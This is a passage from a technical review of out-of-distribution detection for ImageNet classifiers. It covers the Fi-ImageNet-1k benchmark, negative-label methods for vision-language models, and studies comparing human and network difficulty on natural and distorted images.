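Choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes every figure a little optimistic. A user has to pick a detector beforehand and could easily do worse.

Rozumnyi and colleagues emphasise that EVA02-L's error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 3.8 times its rate on NINCO. With a ResNet-50, the two rates are 80.2% and 59.4%, a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio is higher for EVA02-L because switching to it from the ResNet-50 cuts the error on NINCO by 42.5 percentage points but the error on Fi-ImageNet-1k by only 15.2.

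The large gap between NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k doesn't depend on training with the labels of the full ImageNet. EVA02-L trained on those labels, which may have given it an unfair advantage on the older tests. DINOv3-7B learned its features without them. It does much worse than EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD (38.4% against 18.8%), but the two are close on NINCO and on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Contamination makes the older sets look harder than they are. The next-hardest set after Fi-ImageNet-1k is ImageNet-1K-OOD, at 48.2%, but almost a third of its images contain ImageNet objects. On the cleaned sample its rate is 35.7%, which widens the gap between the two sets from 17 points to 29. By AUROC, the full ImageNet-1K-OOD is slightly harder than Fi-ImageNet-1k, with EVA02-L scoring 83.3% on the former and 84.2% on the latter. Cleaning ImageNet-1K-OOD raises EVA02-L's score on it to 91.3%, so Fi-ImageNet-1k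 is again the harder set.

A set of 655 images is small, but not too small for these comparisons. If the images are a random sample and the true rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√[p × (1 − p) / n] = √[0.65 × 0.35 / 655] ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The margin of error is therefore a little under four points either way. Rozumnyi and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other sets, and the average result stayed within 0.13 points of the result on the full set. The set's size limits how well the test can separate the leading detectors, since the top two on each network are less than three points apart.

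### Giving the monitor names for what it hasn't learned

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no correct label for a Denison barb, because it can only choose among known classes. Vision-language models such as CLIP don't have this restriction. They turn a photograph into a list of numbers h(x) and a phrase into another list t, and training makes the two lists similar when the phrase describes the photograph. To classify a photograph, the model compares h(x) with the list t for each class name, so a user can add a class by typing its name.

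Eight such models did worse than the best supervised classifiers when they had only the 1,000 ImageNet names. The two best of them accepted 71.8% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the worst, the smaller of the two original CLIP models in the test, accepted 87.0%. A method called NegLabel then adds "negative labels", names of things outside ImageNet-1K, for the photograph to match instead. The strength of each match is

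a(x, t) = exp[(h(x) · t) / 0.01]

where h(x) · t is the cosine similarity between photograph and name. Dividing by 0.01 turns small differences in similarity into very large differences in strength. If K(x) is the sum of these strengths over the 1,000 known names, and N(x) is their sum over the negative labels, the score is

s(x) = K(x) / [K(x) + N(x)]

The monitor rejects photographs with a low score, because most of their similarity falls on names outside ImageNet-1K.

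In a simplified case with one known name and one negative label, a photograph of the barb has a similarity of 0.24 with the known name, "electric ray", and 0.20 with the negative label, "carpet". The difference of 0.04 makes the match with "electric ray" about 55 times as strong as the match with "carpet", so the score is 55/56, or 98%, and the monitor accepts the photograph. If "Denison barb" is added as a second negative label, with a similarity of 0.30, it matches about 400 times as strongly as "electric ray", and the score drops to 0.2% with the same photograph and model.

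Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists. The table gives FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for the best model, SigLIP2-g, and the average over all eight models.

| Names added to the 1,000 classes | How many | SigLIP2-g | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| WordNet entries unlike any ImageNet class | 5,000 | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Outliers suggested by GPT-5.4 for the whole list of classes | 500 | 64.6% | 70.2% |
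| Lookalikes suggested by GPT-5.4, 20 for each class | about 19,600 | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the OOD images | 522 | 6.0% | 13.8% |

The WordNet list does poorly because its entries are the ones least similar to the known classes, so it is unlikely to include a near relative of the weasel. The lookalikes do better because GPT-5.4 had to name things just outside each class, such as "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd". Adding the WordNet entries to the lookalikes made almost no difference (51.2% for SigLIP2-g).

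The best list depends on which strange objects turn up, and nobody deploying a monitor knows that in advance. On the iNaturalist plants, the WordNet list had an average FPR@95 of 1.2% and the lookalikes 40.4%, the opposite order. A longer list isn't always better, either. With all the lookalikes from ten rounds of questions, about 74 per class, the average error on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose to 60.9%. A likely reason is that some extra names also match ID photographs, which lowers the scores of those photographs and therefore the threshold that lets 95% of ID photographs through.

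The 51.3% may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. GPT-5.4 both wrote the lookalikes and described the photographs for the annotators. If the test set is biased towards things that GPT-5.4 can name, it probably also favours a list of names that GPT-5.4 wrote.

### What the correct names reveal

Rozumnyi and colleagues included the last row of the table to test whether the models' features can separate these photographs at all. It isn't a usable monitor, because it takes its class names from the answers, but it shows that the features can separate them. SigLIP2-g accepts 6.0% of the images when it has the right names and 71.8% when it has only the known ones. Similarly, a network trained on the full ImageNet recognised most of NINCO's fur seals once it had a class for them.

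Most of the difficulty for these models therefore comes from having no alternative to the known classes, rather than from failing to distinguish the images. With the correct names available, Fi-ImageNet-1k is not the hardest set. The eight models average 13.8% on it, 17.0% on ImageNet-OOD and 19.0% on ImageNet-O, although hidden ImageNet objects raise at least the ImageNet-O figure. NINCO is easier, at 5.3%.

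Three things limit what the 6.0% shows. First, the list contained only the 522 correct names, so it had no irrelevant names that ID photographs could match by accident. A real list would have to include those names among tens of thousands of others, and Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't test that mixture. Second, the annotators admitted only images they could name, and names would presumably help less with the photographs they left out as ambiguous. Third, the result concerns models trained on images and text, so it doesn't show that a ResNet-50's features contain the same distinctions.

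### Whether a labeller's mistake makes an image hard

Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the images having passed ImageNet's human verification, which they argue "guarantees they are visually difficult to classify". If this were right, human mistakes would reliably identify images that networks get wrong.

People can approve a wrong label without being misled by what they see, so the guarantee doesn't hold. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which introduced the ReaL relabelling, attributes biases in ImageNet to assigning one label in isolation. A worker who has never heard of an electric ray, and sees no other class to choose, may well accept any unfamiliar fish as one.

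The Denison barb is probably a mistake of this kind. ImageNet's class for electric rays is also named "torpedo", and one of the barb's common names is "red-line torpedo barb". A search for "torpedo" could have returned the barb, and workers who didn't know the animal could have approved it. The slim, striped barb looks nothing like a flat ray, so the confusion came from the shared word. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't say whether monitors accept this photograph.

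The images as a group are hard for monitors all the same, which leaves the question of why. Three other explanations deserve a look.

Closeness to known classes may explain some of the difficulty, since more than half of the set consists of near relatives of the class on the label, and monitors already did badly on such pairs in NINCO. The paper's supplement allows a partial check by giving separate results for these fine-grained images and the ordinary ones. With the vision-language version of MSP, the eight models accept 83.1% of the fine-grained images and 75.6% of the ordinary ones. Closeness matters, but the difference is only 7.5 points. The same models accept 60.9% of NINCO with the same score, so even the ordinary images are about 15 points harder than NINCO.

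The type of negative label matters more for the fine-grained images. When GPT-5.4 had to suggest similar-looking things from different domains, the models accepted 94.9% of the fine-grained images and 69.4% of the ordinary ones. When it had to suggest distinct species of object outside the list, the figures were 71.4% and 68.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't give this split for the supervised classifiers, so it isn't known how much of EVA02-L's 65.0% comes from near relatives.

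Fi-ImageNet-1k comes from the same source as the ID images, which removes the shortcut that Yang and colleagues warned about. Rozumnyi and colleagues designed the set with this in mind, though they acknowledge that some differences in appearance may remain. ImageNet-OOD also has a closely matched source, yet a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K accepts 64.1% of it, compared with 80.2% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. A shared source may explain why both sets are harder than NINCO for this network, but it doesn't explain the 16-point difference between them.

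ImageNet's training images may contain the same kinds of labelling mistakes as its validation images, because both sets came from similar searches and checks. If the 50 validation images for electric ray include a Denison barb, the roughly 1,300 training images for that class may include other barbs. At the validation set's rate of 1.3%, the training set would contain nearly 17,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes. A network could then have learned to classify barbs as electric rays. A monitor that accepts a barb would be accepting a kind of image the network was trained on, even though barbs don't belong in the class.

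Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set and warn that the training images may differ, so the 17,000 is a rough guess. Some indirect evidence suggests that networks learn ImageNet's errors. Kisel and colleagues found that EVA-02 was the most accurate of 13 models on single-object photographs where the old and new labels agree, at 96.4%, but came twelfth where the labels disagree, at 26.8%. InternVL3.5, a vision-language model whose training doesn't rely on ImageNet labels in the same way, went from eleventh to first.

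The counts from the complete relabelling support the same conclusion. EVA-02 gives the old label, or an equivalent one, for about 43,940 of the 48,114 photographs that show a known object. At most 42,570 of these can be correct answers on photographs whose old label is valid. The rest, at least 1,370 or so, must be among the 4,150 photographs whose old label is wrong, so EVA-02 repeats the wrong label for at least about a third of them. Learned mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would visual resemblance, since a wrong label often names a similar-looking object.

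Wrong labels can also weaken detectors more generally. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, many of them trained with incorrect labels. On CIFAR-10, annotators' mistakes in 9% of the training labels lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 96.1% to 87.9%, and that of the largest logit from 91.3% to 84.8%. In these experiments, though, every mislabelled image belonged to one of the known classes, and the OOD images were unrelated to the mislabelled ones. A general weakness would raise the error on every test set, so it can't explain why one network does so much worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO. To explain that gap, the mislabelled training images would have to resemble the test images.

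Learned mistakes may be only part of the explanation, because the vision-language models, which had no training on ImageNet's labels, also do worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO, by 19 points on average with the MSP-like score. The eight supervised classifiers do worse by 42 points, but this larger gap is not clear evidence of learned mistakes, since the ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K, has a gap of just 21 points. The gap is largest for networks that do well on NINCO, whatever labels they trained on.

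A direct test would be to remove the "electric ray" training images that show barbs, along with similar mistakes in other classes, and retrain the network. If monitors then rejected many more of the 655 images, learned mistakes would be responsible for the earlier failures to reject them. No one has reported such an experiment.

The most relevant human judgments here may be ReImageNet's, which are more recent than ImageNet's. Of the 655 images, 450 came from photographs that ReImageNet's trained annotators had marked "uncertain", and the other 205 from those they had confidently placed outside ImageNet. The original workers had mislabelled both groups, but the trained annotators were in doubt only about the first. The share of fine-grained images is similar in the two groups (53.6% and 57.1%), so closeness to known classes shouldn't distort a comparison much. If monitors accepted far more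 of the 450 than of the 205, human doubt would be a useful sign that an image is hard for monitors. Rozumnyi and colleagues have the data for this comparison but don't report it.

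## Whether people can tell which photographs networks will get wrong

Several teams have compared human judgments with network errors on in-distribution images. Some asked people to predict which photographs a network would misclassify. Others asked people to name the objects and compared their mistakes with the networks'. The two tasks can give different results, because a birdwatcher may correctly predict that a network will misclassify a distant, half-hidden heron and still name the bird easily.

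### Images on which all networks agree

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Most were versions of ResNet-18 that differed in one setting, such as the learning rate or the order of the training images. On average, the 13 networks classified 69% of the 50,000 validation images correctly.

Meding and colleagues call an image trivial if every network they tested gets it right and impossible if every network gets it wrong. Across the 13 networks, 48.2% of the images were trivial and 14.3% were impossible. If every image were equally difficult and the networks made their mistakes independently, only about 0.8% of the images (0.69¹³) would be trivial and almost none would be impossible.

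They repeated the count with 11 networks chosen to be very different from one another. These included a vision transformer, CLIP, a heavily compressed network and one that had learned its features from unlabelled images.

| Share of the validation set | 13 ResNet-18 variants | 11 different networks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| Impossible | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| In between | 37.5% | 42.5% |

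Meding and colleagues allow one network to disagree with the rest in their figures for the 11 networks, although elsewhere they define the groups by full agreement. The shares with full agreement may therefore be smaller.

A photograph is "impossible" only relative to the networks tested. In Guo's experiment with 66 classifiers, only 3.8% of the validation images were misclassified by every one.

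### Picking the easier photograph of a pair

Nine observers each looked at 149 pairs of validation images. Each pair had a trivial image and an impossible one, and observers picked the one they thought would be easier for a network, with no time limit. They were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%. Two of the nine knew nothing about research on these networks.

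The observers also tended to go wrong on the same pairs. Meding and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is the agreement between two observers on which items they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement expected from their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two people are each right 81% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%, of the pairs. κ is zero at that level of agreement and one when agreement is perfect. The average κ between observers was 0.59, which means they agreed on about 87% of the pairs. People evidently share an idea of what a hard photograph looks like. They also share the mistakes that come with it, so a vote among several observers would improve on a single observer less than if their mistakes were unrelated.

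### Why the images in between are harder to predict

The pairs left out every image between the two extremes, about two-fifths of the validation set. The 81% accuracy on the extremes probably overstates how well people would do on the rest.

A simple model gives an idea of the difference. Suppose each image looks more or less easy to a person, and that perceived ease follows a bell curve with the same spread among trivial and impossible images. The chance of picking the right image from a pair is then

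accuracy = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An accuracy of 81% corresponds to a d of 1.26. If perceived ease rises steadily with the share of networks that get an image right, two images half as far apart have a d of 0.63, and people would pick correctly 67% of the time. For two images a fifth as far apart, such as one that 60% of networks get right and one that 40% get right, the accuracy would be 57%.

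Pairs also make the task easier than judging single photographs, because the observer knows that exactly one of the two is impossible. Under the same model, a person who sorts single images into "trivial" and "impossible" with a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages would be right about 74% of the time. Of 1,000 validation images, about 115 are impossible and 460 are trivial. The person would flag 85 of the impossible images as impossible, but also 122 of the trivial ones, which are easy for every network. The 425 images in between would add further mistakes.

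Networks also disagree with one another about these middle images. On the whole validation set, error consistency between the ResNet-18 variants was about 0.7. After Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, it fell close to zero for many pairs of networks. Part of that drop comes from removing the images on which all the networks agreed, although any two networks could still have agreed on the rest. Where consistency is near zero, one network's errors don't help predict another's, so a person trying to predict errors would have to know which network is being tested.

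Disagreement among people doesn't identify the middle images either. Meding and colleagues found 607 of these images that four people had classified in an earlier laboratory experiment, and all four had agreed on 85% of them.

### Difficulties that people and networks share

To find out what makes an image hard, Meding and colleagues showed eight observers 100 trivial images, 100 impossible ones and 100 in between. The observers counted the object categories in each image and said whether there was a main category and whether the objects appeared in an unusual way, such as at an unusual size or from an unusual viewpoint.

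| Observers' answer | Average accuracy of the networks |
|---|---|
| The image has a main category | 64% |
| It may have one | 44% |
| It has none | 37% |
| The presentation is normal | 61% |
| It is slightly odd | 55% |
| It is very odd | 34% |

The correlation between the number of categories and the networks' accuracy was −0.37, so the number of categories accounts for about 14% (0.37 squared) of the variation in accuracy. It would probably account for less in the full validation set, because this sample has a higher proportion of extreme images, which tend to strengthen a correlation. Meding and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the three groups.

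Cluttered photographs are hard for people and networks partly because each photograph has only one label. If a photograph of a desk shows a laptop, a mug and a lamp but is labeled "lamp", a person or network that answers "mug" is marked wrong.

Anyone who names the object correctly is also marked wrong when the image's label is wrong. Meding and colleagues flagged suspect labels with an automatic tool and found that these labels had little influence on the number of impossible images. The tool probably missed many wrong labels, given how often Guo found them among the images that networks fail on.

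Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, generated images to study causes of difficulty, such as occlusion and small size, separately. They had GPT-4 write descriptions at three levels of difficulty and DALL-E 3 turn them into pictures. In an easy picture, a golden retriever is fully visible, while in a hard one it lies in a pile of leaves with only its snout and one eye showing. The set has 36,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, and the images vary in ten attributes.

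Ten people compared pairs drawn from 900 of these images and picked the harder image in each pair. Huang and colleagues used these choices to give every image a difficulty score, and the scores correlated with the intended difficulty level at 0.87. The networks' accuracy also fell from each level to the next. When the attribute was size, all six networks in one comparison did well on the easy and medium images but struggled with the hard ones, which often showed many tiny objects.

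Huang and colleagues also grouped the images into sets of three, one from each level, and checked whether a network that got a harder image right had also got the easier ones right. For each of 12 networks, this held in at least 84% of the sets. Differences in average accuracy between the levels can produce most of that figure. If a network got 90% of easy images, 75% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones right, and its three results in each set were independent, the pattern would still hold in 80% of the sets. The experiment therefore shows that hiding most of a dog makes recognition harder on average, but it gives much less evidence that people can predict a network's result on a particular image.

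Real photographs show a similar link between human hesitation and network errors. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and repeated the original labelling task. At least ten workers judged each candidate image, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then built three test sets of 10,000 images each and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

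| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in network accuracy from the original validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 71% | – |
| New images matched to the original's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| New images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| New images that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

Among the new images, networks did worse on the sets whose images workers selected less often, even though the labels were correct. The 14-point difference is about as large as the range in accuracy among the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet that Recht and colleagues tested. But selection frequency can't be the only influence. The original validation set has the lowest average frequency of the four sets, yet networks do almost 12 points better on it than on the matched set.

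Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to how people screen an OOD test set, because workers decided whether each image belonged to a class. Recht and colleagues warn that keeping only images with high annotator agreement biases the selection by excluding harder images.

### How the choice of images favours one side

It is awkward to test people on ImageNet because it has so many classes. The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1% with five guesses per image, comes from one person who labelled 1,500 images, as Ho-Phuoc (2018) points out in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. A second person had an error rate of 12% on 258 images. Ho-Phuoc tested people on CIFAR-10 instead, which has ten classes.

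Sixty students each labelled 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, giving each image six labels. Ho-Phuoc then sorted the images into seven levels by how many of the six labels were wrong.

| Level of human difficulty | People who were wrong | Images | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | 7,929 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 1,247 | 83% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 398 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 212 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 121 | 33% |
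| 6 | 5 of 6 | 64 | 17% |
| 7 | 6 of 6 | 29 | 0% |

Overall, the students were right 93.9% of the time and the best network 97.0%. Almost all the networks beat people at the hardest levels. Even LeNet, a simple network designed for handwritten characters, did so from level 4 upwards.

Much of this result comes from how the levels are defined. Level 7 contains the images that all six people missed, so a network beats them if it gets a single image right. Six new people would probably get some of those images right too. A fairer test would use three people's answers to set the level and the other three people's answers to measure human accuracy.

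Human mistakes still help to predict the network's. The best network misclassified 1.36% of the level 1 images, which all six people had named correctly, or about 108 images. It made about 304 mistakes in all, so about 196 were among the other 2,071 images, where at least one person had been wrong. That is an error rate of 9.5%, seven times the rate on level 1. But more than a third of the network's mistakes were on level 1 images, and checking where people disagree would not have revealed any of those.

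Recht and colleagues took about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, those that the most networks had misclassified, and asked nine graduate students to name the objects. The students' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% and averaged 77%. This is well below the 94% that Ho-Phuoc's students reached on the full test set, although different people took part. Images that are hard for networks therefore seem to be harder than usual for people too.

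The students did equally well, at 78%, on the hardest images from a new CIFAR-10 test set. The networks' accuracy had dropped by 3 to 15 points on that set overall. Recht and colleagues take this as a sign that the new images are harder only for networks. They call the experiment preliminary, and comparing only the hardest 5% of each set can't establish whether the rest are equally hard for people. They also inspected the new images that every network got wrong and judged them all recognisable, but they had chosen those images themselves.

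### Knowledge and training

Some causes of difficulty, such as the need for expert knowledge, affect people and networks to very different degrees. Meding and colleagues found that about 60% of ImageNet's bird photographs are trivial for networks and fewer than 5% are impossible. For a group that includes tools and containers, only 20% are trivial and 10% are impossible. The ten classes on which their standard ResNet-18 did best include the limpkin, a wading bird, and the earthstar, a fungus. The ten worst include ladles, spatulas and letter openers.

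Most people would find a spatula much easier to name than a limpkin, though Meding and colleagues didn't test this. A network can learn the limpkin from hundreds of labelled examples, while a person without an interest in birds may never have heard of it. But some of the classes that are hard for networks would also trouble people, because their labels overlap with others. For example, "sunglass" is among the ten worst classes, and ImageNet has a separate class for "sunglasses".

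Training can also help a network with images that people find unclear. Recht and colleagues found that about 800 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 original test images are near-copies of training images. Most classifiers get 99% to 100% of these right. The students in Ho-Phuoc's experiment could also browse the training images, but none looked through all 50,000.

Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such cases with three measures of difficulty for each CIFAR-10 test image:

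- For people, they measured how often about 50 annotators disagreed with the official label.
- For the data, they checked how many of the training images with the most similar pixels had a different label.
- For the network, they counted the layers it needed before the nearest training images consistently matched its final answer.

Some images that people found difficult had very similar neighbours in the training set. For these images, the network's prediction settled on the correct answer in the early layers, with more confidence than the visible object seemed to justify.

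Meng and colleagues also found images that were easy for people but the network got wrong. One shows an aeroplane directly from the side, so its wings are hard to see, and the network called it a ship. In others, the network seems to have mistaken an aircraft's vapour trail for the neck or leg of a bird. These are selected examples, and Meng and colleagues don't give an overall correlation between human and network difficulty.

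### Unusual poses and viewing time

Networks can fail to recognize objects from unusual viewpoints that give people little trouble when they have time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of ImageNet object, upright and rotated, without a background. People and networks chose between two names for each image.

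Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150. A flickering pattern immediately followed each image to interrupt further processing. The participants later saw the same images without a time limit and took about two seconds on average.

| Who answered | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
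| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The selection of images again put networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, an EfficientNet, had misclassified them, and they used its wrong answer as the alternative name. On those 45, the five vision networks averaged 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the 51 poses that the EfficientNet had recognised, they averaged 80.0%, still far below the nearly perfect score of people without a time limit, so selection explains only part of the gap between networks and people.

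People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the vision networks, but they failed on different images. Error consistency was significantly higher between two networks than between a network and a group of people. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people chose the right name. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which at a glance looks like a lampshade.

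Observers in Meding and colleagues' second experiment noticed when objects were presented oddly, and networks did badly on the images the observers called very odd. A person can therefore recognise that an unusual pose might mislead a network and still name the object easily. The prediction may not hold for every model, because Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, did almost as well on unusual poses as people who had no time limit.

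### From known classes to unknown ones

All these experiments used ID images and measured the classifier's mistakes rather than a monitor's. The results suggest that human doubt and monitor errors are related, since people and networks share several sources of difficulty. They don't show the strength or direction of that relationship, and the 81% is not an estimate of how well people would predict a monitor's mistakes.

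Near-copies in the training set help a network classify an ambiguous in-distribution (ID) image. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a class that should be absent from training, so any similar training images must be mislabeled. For example, the electric ray class may contain photographs of Denison barbs. Such mislabeled images may make a monitor more likely to accept the OOD image by mistake.

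Clutter could also make a photograph harder for the classifier but easier for the monitor. Huang and colleagues checked their difficulty levels against the confidence of six classifiers and report that harder images tended to get lower confidence, as intended. If a jumble of unfamiliar objects lowers the classifier's confidence in the same way, a monitor that uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) will correctly reject the photograph, and an observer who picked it as hard for a network would be right about the classifier but wrong about the monitor.

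Networks can also get a sharp, centred photograph of a single animal wrong. Most close-ups of a Galápagos fur seal would look easy by the criteria that Meding and colleagues' observers used, because they show one main object in an ordinary way. But MSP, used with the pretrained vision transformer that did best on NINCO, accepted every fur seal in the test set as in-distribution.

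## Whether people and networks fail on the same distorted images

Natural photographs vary in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why one is difficult. Researchers can instead make the same photograph harder in small steps, by adding blur or noise or lowering the contrast, and compare people and networks at each step. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* with 31 networks and photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and chairs.

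Xu and colleagues call distorted images "out-of-distribution" (OOD) according to how far human accuracy falls, but in ImageNet's test sets the term refers to new classes. Blurring a photo of a car doesn't change its class, so by the second definition all of their images are in-distribution (ID), and the distortions are a covariate shift.

### A scale based on human accuracy

The human answers come from model-vs-human, a public benchmark built from laboratory experiments. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then picked one of the 16 categories. Xu and colleagues used 14 of the benchmark's 17 sets of distorted images, many of which come in several strengths. Each combination of distortion and strength is one condition, which makes 65 distorted conditions, with four people in each.

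The strength settings of different distortions have no common unit, so Xu and colleagues put all the conditions on one scale based on human accuracy. They first convert each person's accuracy a into a logit:

logit(a) = ln[a / (1 − a)]

This spreads out scores close to 100%, where most people's results on undistorted images are bunched together. They then calculate Glass's delta, which measures the drop in units of the normal variation between people:

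Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without distortion) / standard deviation of the logits without distortion

The 28 scores on undistorted images have a mean logit of 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone gets 70% right in some condition, the logit is 0.85 and Δ is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or −4.6. At 50% accuracy, Δ is −7.6, and at 6.25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 16 categories, it is −17.3. By this measure, a particular high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail, is about as hard for people as a particular blur, although the two look very different.

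Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves fitted best, and the researchers treat each one as a separate regime of difficulty.

| Regime | Human accuracy | Agreement between people on which images are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About the same as without distortion | Few errors to compare |
| Near | Moderately lower | High, and similar for most distortions |
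| Far | Much lower, at a rate that depends on the distortion | Lower and more variable |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Very low |

Of the 65 conditions, Xu and colleagues left 11 extreme ones out of the comparison with networks because people's answers in those conditions contain almost no information about the image.

The borders between the regimes partly depend on which distortion strengths the original experimenters chose, because the curves describe clusters of tested conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the far group is spread out because it has few conditions. Testing more strengths in that range could move the borders or change the number of groups.

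Some evidence suggests that the scale captures more than accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared which wrong categories people chose in different conditions. The patterns of mistakes were 0.60 standard deviations more similar within a regime than between regimes, but only 0.16 standard deviations more similar within a distortion type than between types. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns may look alike by chance because mild distortions cause few mistakes.

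### Where networks do better and where people do

In the reference regime, networks are usually more accurate than people. Under stronger distortion, whether people or networks are more accurate depends on the type of distortion. People often do better than networks on heavily blurred images, where convolutional networks do especially poorly. Some transformers do well on high-pass filtered images. Human accuracy varies less across types of distortion than network accuracy does.

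People used to have a much clearer advantage over networks on distorted images. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that networks matched or beat people on good-quality images but did much worse than people on distorted ones. The gap may have narrowed partly because networks now train on web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or badly compressed.

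*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests networks on six artificial distortions designed to be unlikely to appear in their training data. Nineteen students classified 11,400 images between them, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. The table compares the most accurate person with the most accurate of 58 networks. It also shows one large vision transformer's accuracy before and after extra training on images with these distortions.

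| Distortion | Best person or best network? | Transformer before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers: other image patches cover parts of the object | Network, by a wide margin | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Geometric shapes cover the image | Network, by a wide margin | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| A checkerboard of bright and dark squares | Network, by a wide margin | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | Similar | 45.2% | 80.6% |
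| Glitches: shifted strips and colours | Similar | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | Similar, with people ahead at the highest strength | 51.2% | 93.6% |

The gains from extra training show that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. The transformer had missed many of them because it hadn't learned to use that information. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network uses cues that people don't.

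### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy can still fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this, the same κ that Meding and colleagues used for pairs of natural photographs. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. Two different wrong answers to the same image still count as agreement. If two observers have accuracies a and b and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

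expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose a person gets 80% of the images right and a network gets 70% right. If their mistakes were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If they actually agree on 72% of the images, error consistency is (0.72 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.26. Out of 100 images, both are right on 61 and both are wrong on 11, compared with the 56 and 6 expected from unrelated mistakes.

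If a person and two networks each get 80 of 100 images right, the images are equally hard for all three as measured by average accuracy.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Network and person both right | 75 | 64 |
| Network and person both wrong | 15 | 4 |
| Only the person wrong | 5 | 16 |
| Only the network wrong | 5 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 68% |
| Error consistency | 0.69 | 0 |

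Network A misclassifies 75% of the images that the person missed. Network B misclassifies only 20% of them, the same as its error rate on the other images. Removing the 20 images that the person missed would lower network A's error rate from 20% to about 6% but leave network B's at 20%.

### How often networks fail where people fail

Real networks fall between these two cases, and early ones were closer to network B. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested 16 convolutional networks on silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the last two. On all three, the networks agreed with one another more than people did.

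*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) compared 52 newer networks with 90 people. Even the best networks agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with each other. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), which tested children as well as adults, reported a larger gap on its distorted images. Agreement averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between networks and people.

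Networks have become more accurate, but their errors still don't closely match people's. In Li and colleagues' experiment, error consistency between networks and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks on other images. Xu and colleagues found that people agreed with each other more than with almost any network.

Xu and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that people and networks gave. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers chose the same wrong category for images they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. In the near regime, several networks agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. A mild distortion can therefore lead a person and a network to the same wrong answer, even though the two often fail on different images. When images lost much of their contrast, people agreed closely on which ones were hard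 but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

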